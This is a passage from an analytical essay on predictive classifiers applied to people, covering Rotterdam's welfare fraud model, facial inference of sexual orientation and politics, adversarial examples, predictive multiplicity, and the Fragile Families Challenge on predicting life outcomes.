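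How well the model worked is disputed. According to internal documents, it was 50% more accurate than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that found a breach, about 32 of every 100 people flagged had broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the work, called the model "essentially random guessing". In a review dated January 2023, before the journalists published their findings, the city says that from 2018 to 2021 investigations based on the model led to more stopped benefits and repayments than random or themed ones. It adds that the investigating officials did not know how each person had been selected, which makes the comparison fairer. An investigation could end with officials in someone's home, reportedly counting toothbrushes. The improvement was small for such an intrusive procedure, though on these figures Mitchell's phrase goes too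 far.

The number of people affected is also unclear. Lighthouse Reports says that the city referred the top 10% of about 30,000 recipients, which would be 3,000 people, but also that it selected about 1,000 a year. The figures may differ because officials skipped people they had investigated the year before. An earlier Lighthouse report, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, says that since 2018 the city had investigated thousands of people with high scores and stopped the benefits of hundreds, in some cases presumably correctly.

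Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, having changed the selection of features four times without removing the bias. The city later accepted the journalists' overall findings. At the end of 2021 it began preparing a successor, which it planned to train only on people it had selected at random. Staff would leave out any feature whose correlation with a protected characteristic, such as sex or age, was 0.3 or more. Weaker correlations can still add up, so they also planned to check the final list of people selected. If 40% of recipients were women, 40% of the people on the list should be women.

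The random sample would have removed the distortion from tips and themed investigations. But Gemeente Rotterdam also claimed that the new model would by definition be more effective than random selection, because its training data came from random checks. That does not follow, because a model can learn nothing useful from even a perfect sample if the features have little to do with breaking the rules. The city later abandoned the new model too, according to a press report quoted in a councillor's question to Gemeente Rotterdam.

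### Readable people, unreadable models

Critics of such systems stress the inequality between the institutions that use them and the people they assess. Rotterdam held details of recipients' relationships and mental health, while the people it investigated could not clearly see how the model contributed to their selection, according to *gekleurde technologie*, a summary of a 2021 report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam. Kou and colleagues connect this inequality with the anthropologist David Graeber's work on paperwork. Patients have to learn complicated rules to avoid being refused care, but the officials who apply the rules need not make the same effort to understand the patients.

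The journalists' experience supports the criticism. They sent over 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code. It handed over the model file after they raised the possibility of going to court. They got the training data by accident, because the city had left real records in the code behind some charts. The process took about two years, and a welfare recipient who gets a letter from the welfare office could not manage anything close to it.

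The city could use its records to rank recipients, but that did not mean it understood them. Its staff could not explain the language code or get rid of the bias. The city wanted the system's planned successor to be explainable, but rated it as hard to describe both fully and briefly to an average resident.

There is also a case for recording more people. Someone who has always paid her rent in cash may have no credit history, and a lender that relies on scores may refuse her for that reason alone. Missing records also make it harder for governments to distribute aid. When Covid-19 reached Togo, the government had no full register of poor households. *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (2022), by Emily Aiken, Suzanne Bellue and colleagues, describes how researchers used survey data to train a model to estimate poverty from mobile phone records. The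 government used the model to choose who received cash payments.

The phone model wrongly left out 4 to 21% fewer poor people than choosing people by region, the realistic alternative. Its exclusion errors were still 9 to 35% higher than those of a complete register would have been, and it had no data on people without a phone. Poor households in Togo were harmed because too little about them was on record, whereas the harm in Rotterdam came from how the city used its extensive records. Objecting to legibility itself would therefore do little to help the Togolese households.

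### Who can adapt to the criteria

When people know how an institution judges them, they change the features it measures. Scott's example is a French tax on doors and windows, which officials counted to estimate a house's size quickly. Peasants responded by building homes with fewer openings, and their health suffered for more than a century. Borrowers do something similar when they request higher credit limits to improve their scores. But some people can adapt more easily than others because they have money or time, or know someone who understands the system.

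Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan study the consequences mathematically in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019). An invented lender illustrates the mechanism. It wants to accept everyone whose true creditworthiness is 10 or more, but it can see only a score. Richer applicants can afford to raise their scores by 2 points without becoming any more creditworthy, and poorer applicants by 1 point. The lender knows this and sets its threshold above 10 to compensate:

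| Threshold | Richer applicants accepted | Poorer applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 and above | 10 and above |
| 11.5 | 9.5 and above | 10.5 and above |
| 12 | 10 and above | 11 and above |

The lender can get the decision right for one group at most. With a threshold of 11.5, it accepts some richer applicants who are not creditworthy and refuses some poorer ones who are. Hu and colleagues show that the best threshold for such an institution produces these errors whenever the groups' costs differ. They also found cases in which a subsidy meant to help the poorer group, such as paying for advice, left both groups worse off and benefited only the institution, because it responded by raising its threshold.

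Their model assumes that adapting changes only the score, but some changes are real improvements. A borrower who pays off a debt raises her score and becomes more likely to repay the next loan, so publishing that criterion may help both her and the lender. Rotterdam's recipients could have adapted much less, even if the city had published all its criteria. Nobody can change their age or the length of a past relationship, and learning Dutch takes years.

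## The claim that classifiers see what people cannot

Rotterdam's model was only modestly better than checking people at random. But some classifiers outperform human judges, and their makers may say this is because the software picks up patterns too subtle for people to notice. An institution that believes this has a reason to trust results it cannot explain. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) argues that such claims give institutions power over people without making anyone accountable for it.

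### From Weber to deep learning

Campolo and Crawford start from the sociologist Max Weber, who said in a 1917 lecture that the modern world had undergone "disenchantment". People had once explained events by mysterious forces, but now they believed they could in principle master everything by calculation. Weber did not mean that everyone understood the things around them. Someone riding a tram usually has no idea how it moves, but she assumes an engineer could tell her.

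Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. It consists entirely of calculation, which fits Weber's description, but even the engineers cannot fully explain why it works so well. Campolo and Crawford collect remarks in which researchers use the language of magic. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, called the success of deep networks on images and speech "still a kind of magic". Pedro Domingos wrote in 2012 that successful applications require a good deal of "black art". At Google, François Chollet complained of "folklore and magic spells", and Ali Rahimi compared the field to alchemy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had compared artificial intelligence to alchemy in 1965, because he thought that early successes in both had hidden the weakness of the ideas behind them.

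Scientists normally treat a good prediction as evidence for a causal theory. Much work in deep learning has no such theory, and researchers treat accuracy alone as enough reason to use the system. This may be harmless when the system sorts holiday photographs, but Campolo and Crawford object to relying on accuracy alone to decide who is gay, who is a credit risk or whether a crime was gang-related. Such categories depend on context and change over time, and people disagree about them. When designers choose a classifier's labels, they settle these disagreements without political debate, and high accuracy makes the labels look like something they discovered.

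The designers can also escape responsibility. If nobody can explain the classifier, they can respond to any harm by saying they couldn't have known. If it is more accurate than people, anyone who objects seems to be defending human error. Campolo and Crawford call this combination "enchanted determinism", meaning talk that presents deep learning as beyond explanation and yet as revealing fixed truths about people.

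Campolo and Crawford are concerned with systems that succeed by the measures their makers chose. The American hospital score described earlier would have been a good example. It predicted medical spending well but understated Black patients' needs, and predicting spending more accurately would not have solved the problem. Their concern differs from a complaint about hype, which is that a product does not work as advertised, because a fair test could settle that complaint.

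### A Go champion and a panda

AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished experts, and a reporter for Wired called the move beautiful and the program's talents "rather mysterious". Campolo and Crawford reply, correctly, that AlphaGo was doing mathematical optimisation on an enormous scale, but they also claim that it analysed every possible move. That would be impossible, because a typical position allows about 250 moves, which gives over 15 million ways to play the next three. AlphaGo used one neural network to pick out promising moves, looked some way ahead along those, and used a second network to help estimate who was winning. The first network put the chance that a human would play move 37 at about 1 in 10,000, but the search favoured it anyway.

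AlphaGo had therefore found something that experts overlooked, and the rules of Go give an undisputed test of whether it helped to win. People could also learn from it. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the players made better decisions after programs like AlphaGo appeared. A fraud classifier has no equally undisputed test of success, because its target depends on what officials decided to record as fraud.

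Even in Go, "superhuman" describes performance against the usual opponents. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also given a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a newer program that plays far above human level. The opponent won over 97% of its games against KataGo, using a strategy that a human expert could learn but that would fail against ordinary amateurs.

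Image classifiers have similar weaknesses. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. The most famous one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. A network correctly classified a photograph as a panda, with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, the network classified it as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence.

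A simple weighted sum shows how this is possible. Suppose that

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the brightness of one colour in one pixel. An attacker raises x by a tiny amount ε wherever the weight is positive and lowers it by ε wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total change is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 such values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 0.007, each change adds about 0.00007 to the score, and all of them together add about 10.5. To attack a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each value would increase the network's error.

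Campolo and Crawford use the panda to show that accurate classification can occur without understanding, and that people cannot easily detect the resulting failures. Both points are fair, but the paper they took the example from explains it as a result of deep networks behaving too much like simple weighted sums. Campolo and Crawford accept that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so the panda is poor evidence of a danger specific to deep learning.

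A later experiment supports the idea that classifiers can use patterns people cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used photographs of ten kinds of object. For each photograph, they picked one of the ten kinds at random and altered the image imperceptibly so that a network classified it as that kind. They then labelled the photographs with the randomly chosen kinds and trained a new network on them. About nine in ten of these labels would look wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary photographs correctly 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The imperceptible patterns must therefore have carried real information about the objects, though this does not mean that a face carries similar information about someone's private life.

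### Sexual orientation from a photograph

Wang and Kosinski made this claim in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018), which is Campolo and Crawford's main case. They collected photographs from a US dating website and took each person's sexual orientation from their profile. Face++ software located the faces, and paid online workers helped remove unsuitable pictures, including those of anyone who was not white. This left 35,326 images.

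Wang and Kosinski then ran each face through VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise individual people. It turns a face into 4,096 scores that a person can't readily interpret. They condensed these scores and fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Their own classifier was therefore about as simple as Burrell's spam filter, although its inputs came from a deep network.

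From one photograph per person, the classifier achieved an AUC ("area under the curve") of 81% for men and 71% for women. Human judges achieved 61% and 54%. The 81% is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man, and guessing would achieve 50%. Campolo and Crawford mistakenly describe these four figures as the share of faces that the classifier and the judges identified correctly. With five photographs per person, the classifier's AUC rose to 91% for men and 83% for women.

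Half of the people in such pairs are gay, a far higher share than in the population. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang apply their best result for men to a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay and 53 straight.

They give no such figures for a single photograph, but we can estimate them. Suppose the scores of gay and straight men each follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. An AUC of 81% then puts the centres of the curves 1.24 standard deviations apart, from which it follows that about 30 of the top 100 men would be gay. (For five photographs, the same method gives 44, close to the 47 in the note.)

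| How someone picks 100 of the 1,000 men | AUC | Gay | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 7 | 93 |
| Ranking by human judges, one photograph | 61% | about 12 | about 88 |
| Ranking by the classifier, one photograph | 81% | about 30 | about 70 |
| Ranking by the classifier, five photographs | 91% | 47 | 53 |

The classifier is much better than the judges, but it would still be wrong about most of the men it picked. It could do harm anyway, because a government that persecutes gay men might not care about the straight men it accused by mistake.

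Critics also said that calling everyone straight would be more accurate than the classifier, because it would be right about 93% of people rather than 91%. Kosinski and Wang concede the point, but they didn't need to, because the 91% is an AUC, not the share of people classified correctly. A program that called everyone straight would have an AUC of 50%.

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object that such studies strip the context from something intrinsically social. They also consider two categories too few for sexual orientation and suggest adding a third result for uncertain cases. Wang and Kosinski excluded people who identified as bisexual. They correctly reply that the exclusion does not affect their finding about gay and straight people, but it does limit what anyone could infer about a stranger from the classifier's output.

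### What the classifier may have detected

Wang and Kosinski thought the classifier relied partly on facial structure. The gay men in their sample tended to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than the straight men, while the lesbians tended to have larger jaws and smaller foreheads than the straight women. Wang and Kosinski considered these differences consistent with the theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Campolo and Crawford object that consistency with a theory is not evidence of a biological mechanism. They add that one of the reviews Wang and Kosinski cite found no clear evidence of a specific cause of homosexuality.

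Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offer a simpler explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance, habits and orientation. Straight women were more likely than lesbians to wear eyeshadow, and gay people were more likely than straight people to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them. Straight men were 29% more likely than men attracted to other men to work outdoors, which might explain why the average straight male face in Wang and Kosinski's sample was darker, a difference that Wang and Kosinski had suggested was due to testosterone.

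Someone given the survey answers of one lesbian and one straight woman could tell which was which about 63% of the time by guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither do. Adding six more questions about make-up, hair, glasses and outdoor work raised this to 70%, almost the same as the 71% that Wang and Kosinski's classifier achieved from a photograph. Presentation could therefore explain the classifier's result for women, though the survey doesn't prove that it does. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no comparable figure for men, for whom the classifier did better.

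Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also argue that the camera angle can imitate differences in bone structure. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they think straight men take selfies from this angle more often than gay men do. Kosinski and Wang answer that VGG-Face learned to recognise the same person in different pictures, so it should concentrate on features that stay the same. But the model's output also reflects expression and head position. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that the researcher Tom White used it to distinguish happy from neutral expressions with 92% accuracy, and to pick out every head facing right in a set of 576 images.

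In *A Replication Study* (2019), Leuner repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from dating sites, without restricting race or country. His version of the deep learning classifier had an AUC of 68% for men and 77% for women. A second classifier, which used only distances between points on the face, had 62% and 72%. He then reduced each photograph to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, which removed the shape of the facial features. A logistic regression on these colours had an AUC of 63% for men and 72% for women, so it did as well as the classifier that used facial distances.

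The source websites may explain part of this. Leuner downloaded about nine in ten of the gay users' photographs from sites exclusively for gay people, and all of the straight users' photographs from a general site. A classifier could do well on such data by recognising the site from its users' typical lighting or cameras.

Other results count against the critics' specific suggestions. When Leuner balanced the men's photographs so that beards were equally common in both groups, the AUC barely fell. Balancing for glasses had a similar result. He found only weak correlations between sexual orientation and head angle. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had published pairs of photographs of themselves that differed in angle and in glasses, facial hair or make-up. Leuner's classifiers gave both pictures of each person the same label, although six photographs are too few to prove much.

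Leuner's results also fit the hormone theory badly. Wang and Kosinski found that the outline of the face was at least as informative as any other part, and their classifier did better for men. Leuner found that the outline was among the least informative parts, and his classifiers did better for women. If both studies had measured the same effect of hormones on bone structure, one would expect their results to agree on which parts of the face matter.

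Kosinski and Wang also reply that their classifier was similarly accurate on Facebook pictures, and that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women. But Facebook users also choose how to present themselves, and the outline in a picture changes with the camera angle. Kosinski and Wang argue more convincingly that there is a privacy risk even if the classifier detects only grooming and lifestyle, because many of these choices are unconscious and people would find it hard to stop revealing their orientation. In that case, the study is a warning about photographs that people post of themselves, but it doesn't support the idea that the face reveals a fixed inner nature.

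Photographs taken under identical conditions would be a better test, but the two sides disagree about what earlier studies of such photographs found. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that human judges do no better than chance with them, while Kosinski and Wang claim that people do about as well with them as with dating pictures.

### Politics and personality

Most scientists now regard physiognomy, the practice of judging character from the face, as a pseudoscience with a racist history. *Facing Identity*, a 2024 paper, traces its return in computer vision to the late 2010s. In an early example, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang claimed to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces with 89.51% accuracy. Kosinski predicted that software would soon be able to measure people's intelligence and political orientation from their faces.

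In 2021, Kosinski reported that a classifier using pictures from Facebook and a dating site could tell the conservative from the liberal in 72% of pairs of people, compared with 55% for human judges. Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Yilun Wang then carried out a more demanding test in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images of Expressionless Faces* (2024). They photographed 591 people in a laboratory, who wore black T-shirts, removed make-up and jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and looked straight at the camera without smiling.

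After the researchers removed the influence of age, gender and ethnicity, the software's predictions correlated with the participants' political views at 0.22, compared with 0.21 for human raters. If the scores follow the usual bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 means the software would correctly guess about 57% of the time which of two random people was more conservative. When the researchers tried the software on ordinary photographs of 3,401 politicians, the correlation was about 0.13.

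These results suggest that even a carefully standardised face carries a little information about politics. They do not show that software can detect what people cannot, because the human raters did practically as well. The software might do better with more training, since 591 faces are very few to learn from, but much of its earlier advantage may instead have come from how people chose to present themselves.

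In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan and colleagues used software to estimate five personality traits from photographs of 96,000 business school graduates. The estimates helped to predict the graduates' pay, seniority and job changes. The researchers suggest that employers could find such a measure useful and acknowledge that it raises concerns about discrimination.

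If employers favour people with certain faces, software could predict pay from a photograph without measuring personality. An employer who used it to select staff would repeat the favouritism and mistake it for a measurement of personality. A more direct test compares the software's predictions with people's answers to a personality questionnaire. Alexander Kachur, Evgeny Osin and colleagues did this in 2020 with photographs that volunteers had submitted of themselves, and found an average correlation of 0.24. They calculated that predictions this accurate would put two random people in the right order on a personality trait 58% of the time.

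### Simple scores and the language of magic

Most of the harm that Campolo and Crawford describe does not require deep learning. Rotterdam ranked people with decision trees, and lenders were pricing loans by simple credit scores long before deep networks became common. One of Campolo and Crawford's examples, a study of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, also used decision trees. An institution can impose disputed categories on people with a formula as short as Model 1. Deep learning extends the practice to photographs and other material that used to be hard to score, and it makes the scores harder to check, even for insiders. Their argument would be more accurate if it were about institutions that treat predictive success as a sufficient reason for a decision, whatever classifier they use.

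It is also uncertain whether talk of magic makes anyone less accountable. Campolo and Crawford quote researchers and journalists who use such language, but identify no designer who escaped blame because of it. Later writers have developed the argument but have not measured the effect either. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) argues that mystification lets developers claim to have built something powerful while denying responsibility for it. Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, describe claims to magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility.

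Wang and Kosinski's study drew immediate scrutiny. Two large American gay rights organisations called it "junk science", and other researchers looked for simpler explanations of its results. Wang and Kosinski had made their data and code available, which helped outsiders check the work. Describing machine learning as magic does not always shield the people who build it from criticism. Rahimi compared it to alchemy to demand more rigour from his colleagues.

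Some experiments come closer to testing the idea. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, because they are more likely to find it magical. Willingness to use AI is different from willingness to excuse those who build it. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues studied blame more directly in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023). Participants were less likely to hold a company responsible for hiring discrimination when an algorithm had made the decisions, mainly because they did not think of an algorithm as prejudiced. Algorithms may therefore reduce blame, as Campolo and Crawford feared, even when people do not find them mysterious.

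Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that use biometric data such as faces to infer a person's political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things. The ban does not list personality, so it does not clearly cover the kind of software Guenzel and colleagues describe.

The researchers who spoke of magic were mostly puzzled about why deep learning works at all, and theory has since made some progress. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks could memorise images with random labels. The same networks did well on new cases when the labels were correct, although the usual theory predicted that models that flexible would do badly. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues (2019) described a pattern called double descent, in which a model's errors on new cases may rise as it grows, until it is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and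 then fall as it grows further. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler (2018) proved that, under certain conditions, an extremely wide network trains much like a linear model, which mathematicians understand well. Practical networks differ from this ideal, so the explanation remains incomplete.

A complete theory of training would still not explain an individual result. If Wang and Kosinski's classifier labels a man as gay, he may want to know whether his jaw or his glasses made the difference. He cannot learn this from a theorem about wide networks, and would learn more by running the classifier again on a photo of himself without glasses.

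## What a prediction about a person's life can and cannot settle

The "determinism" in Campolo and Crawford's phrase "enchanted determinism" has at least three meanings, and a classifier may fit one without fitting the others. Programmers call a classifier deterministic if it always returns the same result for the same record. Determinism about people is the claim that measurable features fix a person's future, so that a good enough classifier could predict it from her file. Critics also use the word when a classification brings about what it predicts, as when a lender makes someone a bad risk by treating her as one.

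### Same record, different result

The invented benefits office's Model 1 always gives the same record the same score, as do most trained classifiers until someone retrains them. Language models often do not, because they usually choose each word partly at random. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab switched off the random choice, gave a model the same request 1,000 times and still got 80 different answers. The server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the totals differ slightly, occasionally enough to change a word. After He's team rewrote the calculations to give the same totals for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

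A decision can be repeatable without being well founded. For example, an office that investigated everyone with an odd case number would treat the same file the same way every time. Chance also affects how a classifier is trained, through its random starting values and the past cases that happen to be in the data.

Two models can be equally accurate and still classify the same person differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 people wrong. They agree about everyone if they are wrong about the same 200, but disagree about 400 people if their mistakes do not overlap. The harder an outcome is to predict, the more people two equally accurate models can disagree about.

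In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio du Pin Calmon and Berk Ustun measured how often models with similar accuracy make different predictions about the same person, using records of defendants in Florida to predict new arrests. A model 1% less accurate than the best one classified over 17% of the defendants differently. For 44% of all the defendants, at least one model within that margin gave a different classification from the best model.

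The 44% includes defendants about whom only one unusual model disagrees, so it overstates how many decisions are close to a coin toss. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) uses a more informative measure called self-consistency, which is how often models trained on random samples of the same past cases agree about a given person. If a share q of the models flags her, the probability that two models picked at random disagree about her is roughly 2q(1 − q), which is 50% if half of the models flag her and about 2% if 99% do. Cooper also proposes combining the models into a program that abstains when they disagree too much, though the institution must then find another way to decide those cases.

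Suppose a lender has several equally accurate models and rejects a woman whom half of them would have accepted. The lender can show her how its chosen model computed her score, but the decision is arbitrary in the sense that the model's accuracy cannot justify it, because models that would have accepted her are just as accurate.

An arbitrary decision is not necessarily unfair. A programme with 200 places and 300 equally deserving applicants could reasonably draw lots. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrariness becomes a serious moral problem when many institutions use the same classifier, because it shuts the same people out everywhere. If ten lenders each drew lots, an applicant who was unlucky with one could try the next. When several models are equally accurate, an institution also has some freedom to choose among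 them, and one may be simple enough to read.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of whether measurable features determine a person's future is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used a survey that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had questioned parents and teachers, and tested the children, at intervals from birth to age 9.

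The organisers gave teams 12,942 features about each of 4,242 families. For half of the families, they also provided six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Teams had to predict the outcomes that the organisers had withheld. Valid entries came from 160 teams.

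The organisers scored the entries by

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

Guessing the average therefore scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best score for grades was 0.19. Since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9, the typical error was only 10% smaller than if the team had ignored all 12,942 features and predicted the average grade for every child.

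The organisers also compared the entries with a simple model that used only four features. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her education, marital status, and race or ethnicity), and the fourth was a measure from age 9 that was closely related to the outcome. The best entries predicted only slightly better than this model. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the technique, so the errors were probably not due to the teams missing a better method.

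The Challenge showed that a large and carefully designed file on a child's first nine years left most of the variation in the six outcomes unexplained. According to Princeton's policy school (Princeton SPIA, 2020), Sara McLanahan, the sociologist who led the survey, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. The Challenge could not distinguish between these explanations, so its result does not prove that the children's lives were undetermined.

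### Why the predictions failed

For a follow-up, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

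Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people whose recorded features are identical. Learning error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for such people. Suppose two girls have identical records, but one has an average grade of 2 and the other 4. The best possible prediction for both is 3, which is off by 1 for each girl, so the irreducible error is 1. A model that predicts 2.5 has squared errors of 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25. The extra 0.25 is learning error, which better training could remove, but removing the rest would require changing the record or the outcome.

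Some of the irreducible error came from events after age 9. One boy, whom the researchers call Charles, attended an online school and mostly did well while working in the family dining room. In the term when the survey recorded his grades, he was working in the basement instead, where he often played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he got 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

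Other relevant facts already existed but were not recorded. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and Lola did much better than predicted. Sometimes the survey included the right question, but the answer options were too coarse. Hennessey described herself as "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model predicted 2.71 for Hennessey, and she got 1.25.

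Collecting more features would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error. Even if each of the 12,942 features had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible records, so nearly every child's record would be unique and a model would have few similar cases to learn from. Adding more families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. The interviews cannot show how much each type of error contributed, and people may connect events more neatly in hindsight, but their stories help explain why a better algorithm would not have been enough.

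### Larger datasets and newer models

A national register should help if the main problem was the small number of families. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Germans Savcisens and colleagues describe life2vec, a model they trained on Danish labour and health records. It treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. One task was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Life2vec did about 11% better than the next best method, and the press widely reported that it was 78% accurate.

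That 78% came from a test in which half of the people had died. Suppose that in the real population 2% of this age group die within four years, and that the model is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. By the formula for flags given earlier, only about 7% of the people whose deaths it predicted would die in that time. That is still more than three times the average risk, which could interest an insurer.

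*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. Some used a survey, and a smaller group also used government registers covering the whole population. A model based on life2vec and a language model trained on written-out life histories both did slightly worse than a set of decision trees.

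The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of those it identified as future parents had one. Its performance barely improved after the first 100,000 or so training cases, although about 4 million were available. The top five models all missed the same 21% of new parents. The best survey model did at least as well with data on far fewer people, mainly because the survey had asked them whether they intended to have children. A model using only that answer outperformed most of the entries.

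Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best possible predictive performance if chance affected only conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of new parents correctly identified and the share of predicted parents who did have a child into one number between 0 and 1. The register model scored 0.59, and the estimated maximum was 0.88 to 0.96. Chance in reproduction therefore explains only part of the model's shortfall from a perfect score, and better data might still help.

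Some newer results look more impressive. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained on German survey data that correctly predicted both the next event in a person's life and their age at the time in 35.3% of cases, three times the rate of the next-best deep learning model. That is a respectable score because the task is harder than answering one yes/no question, but the model still got the event or the age wrong in almost two-thirds of cases.

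*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of 484 outcomes from the same survey, made to test whether the Challenge had simply picked six difficult ones. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62). But a model using only a child's sex and height at age 9 predicted height about as well as the chosen model. Across all outcomes, the chosen model's median gain over a model with a single feature was 0.01.

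These preliminary results from half of the families concern predictions six years ahead. Welfare offices often predict only weeks or months ahead, which leaves less time for something unexpected to happen. They may also have many more cases, although their records are often less informative than a survey. Cantrell and colleagues conclude that institutions should measure how much accuracy a complex model adds rather than assume it.

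### Ranking groups and knowing about one person

A model can be useful for ranking people even if its R² is low. Eviction in the Fragile Families data was rare, at 6% of families in the training set, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*. Suppose a model divides 1,000 families like this:

| | Families | Evicted | Share |
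|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Low risk | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

Of the 100 families the model rates as high-risk, 30 will be evicted, compared with 30 of the other 900, so the high-risk families are nine times as likely to be evicted. A charity that can advise only 100 families would reach half of those facing eviction by using the model, compared with 10% by choosing at random. Yet the model's R² is only 0.11, because it does not identify which of the high-risk families will lose their homes.

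The charity can accept this, but a landlord who used the same ranking to reject tenants would turn away 70 families who would have kept their homes. The landlord may still save money, as an insurer does by setting premiums on the average claims of a group. But the average cannot justify telling a particular family that they will be evicted. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average precisely even when its members' lives turn out very differently.

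### When a prediction changes the outcome

If a lender predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge her more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict.

Imagine a group of borrowers with identical records. At the lowest interest rate, 10% of them would default. The lender raises the rate in line with the predicted risk p, and the higher payments push more people into default:

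actual risk = 0.10 + 0.4p

The lender begins with a model trained on loans at the lowest rate, so it predicts 0.10. After seeing what happens, it retrains the model on the new outcomes, and keeps doing so:

| Round | Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.162 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 0.165 |
| Eventually | 0.167 | 0.167 |

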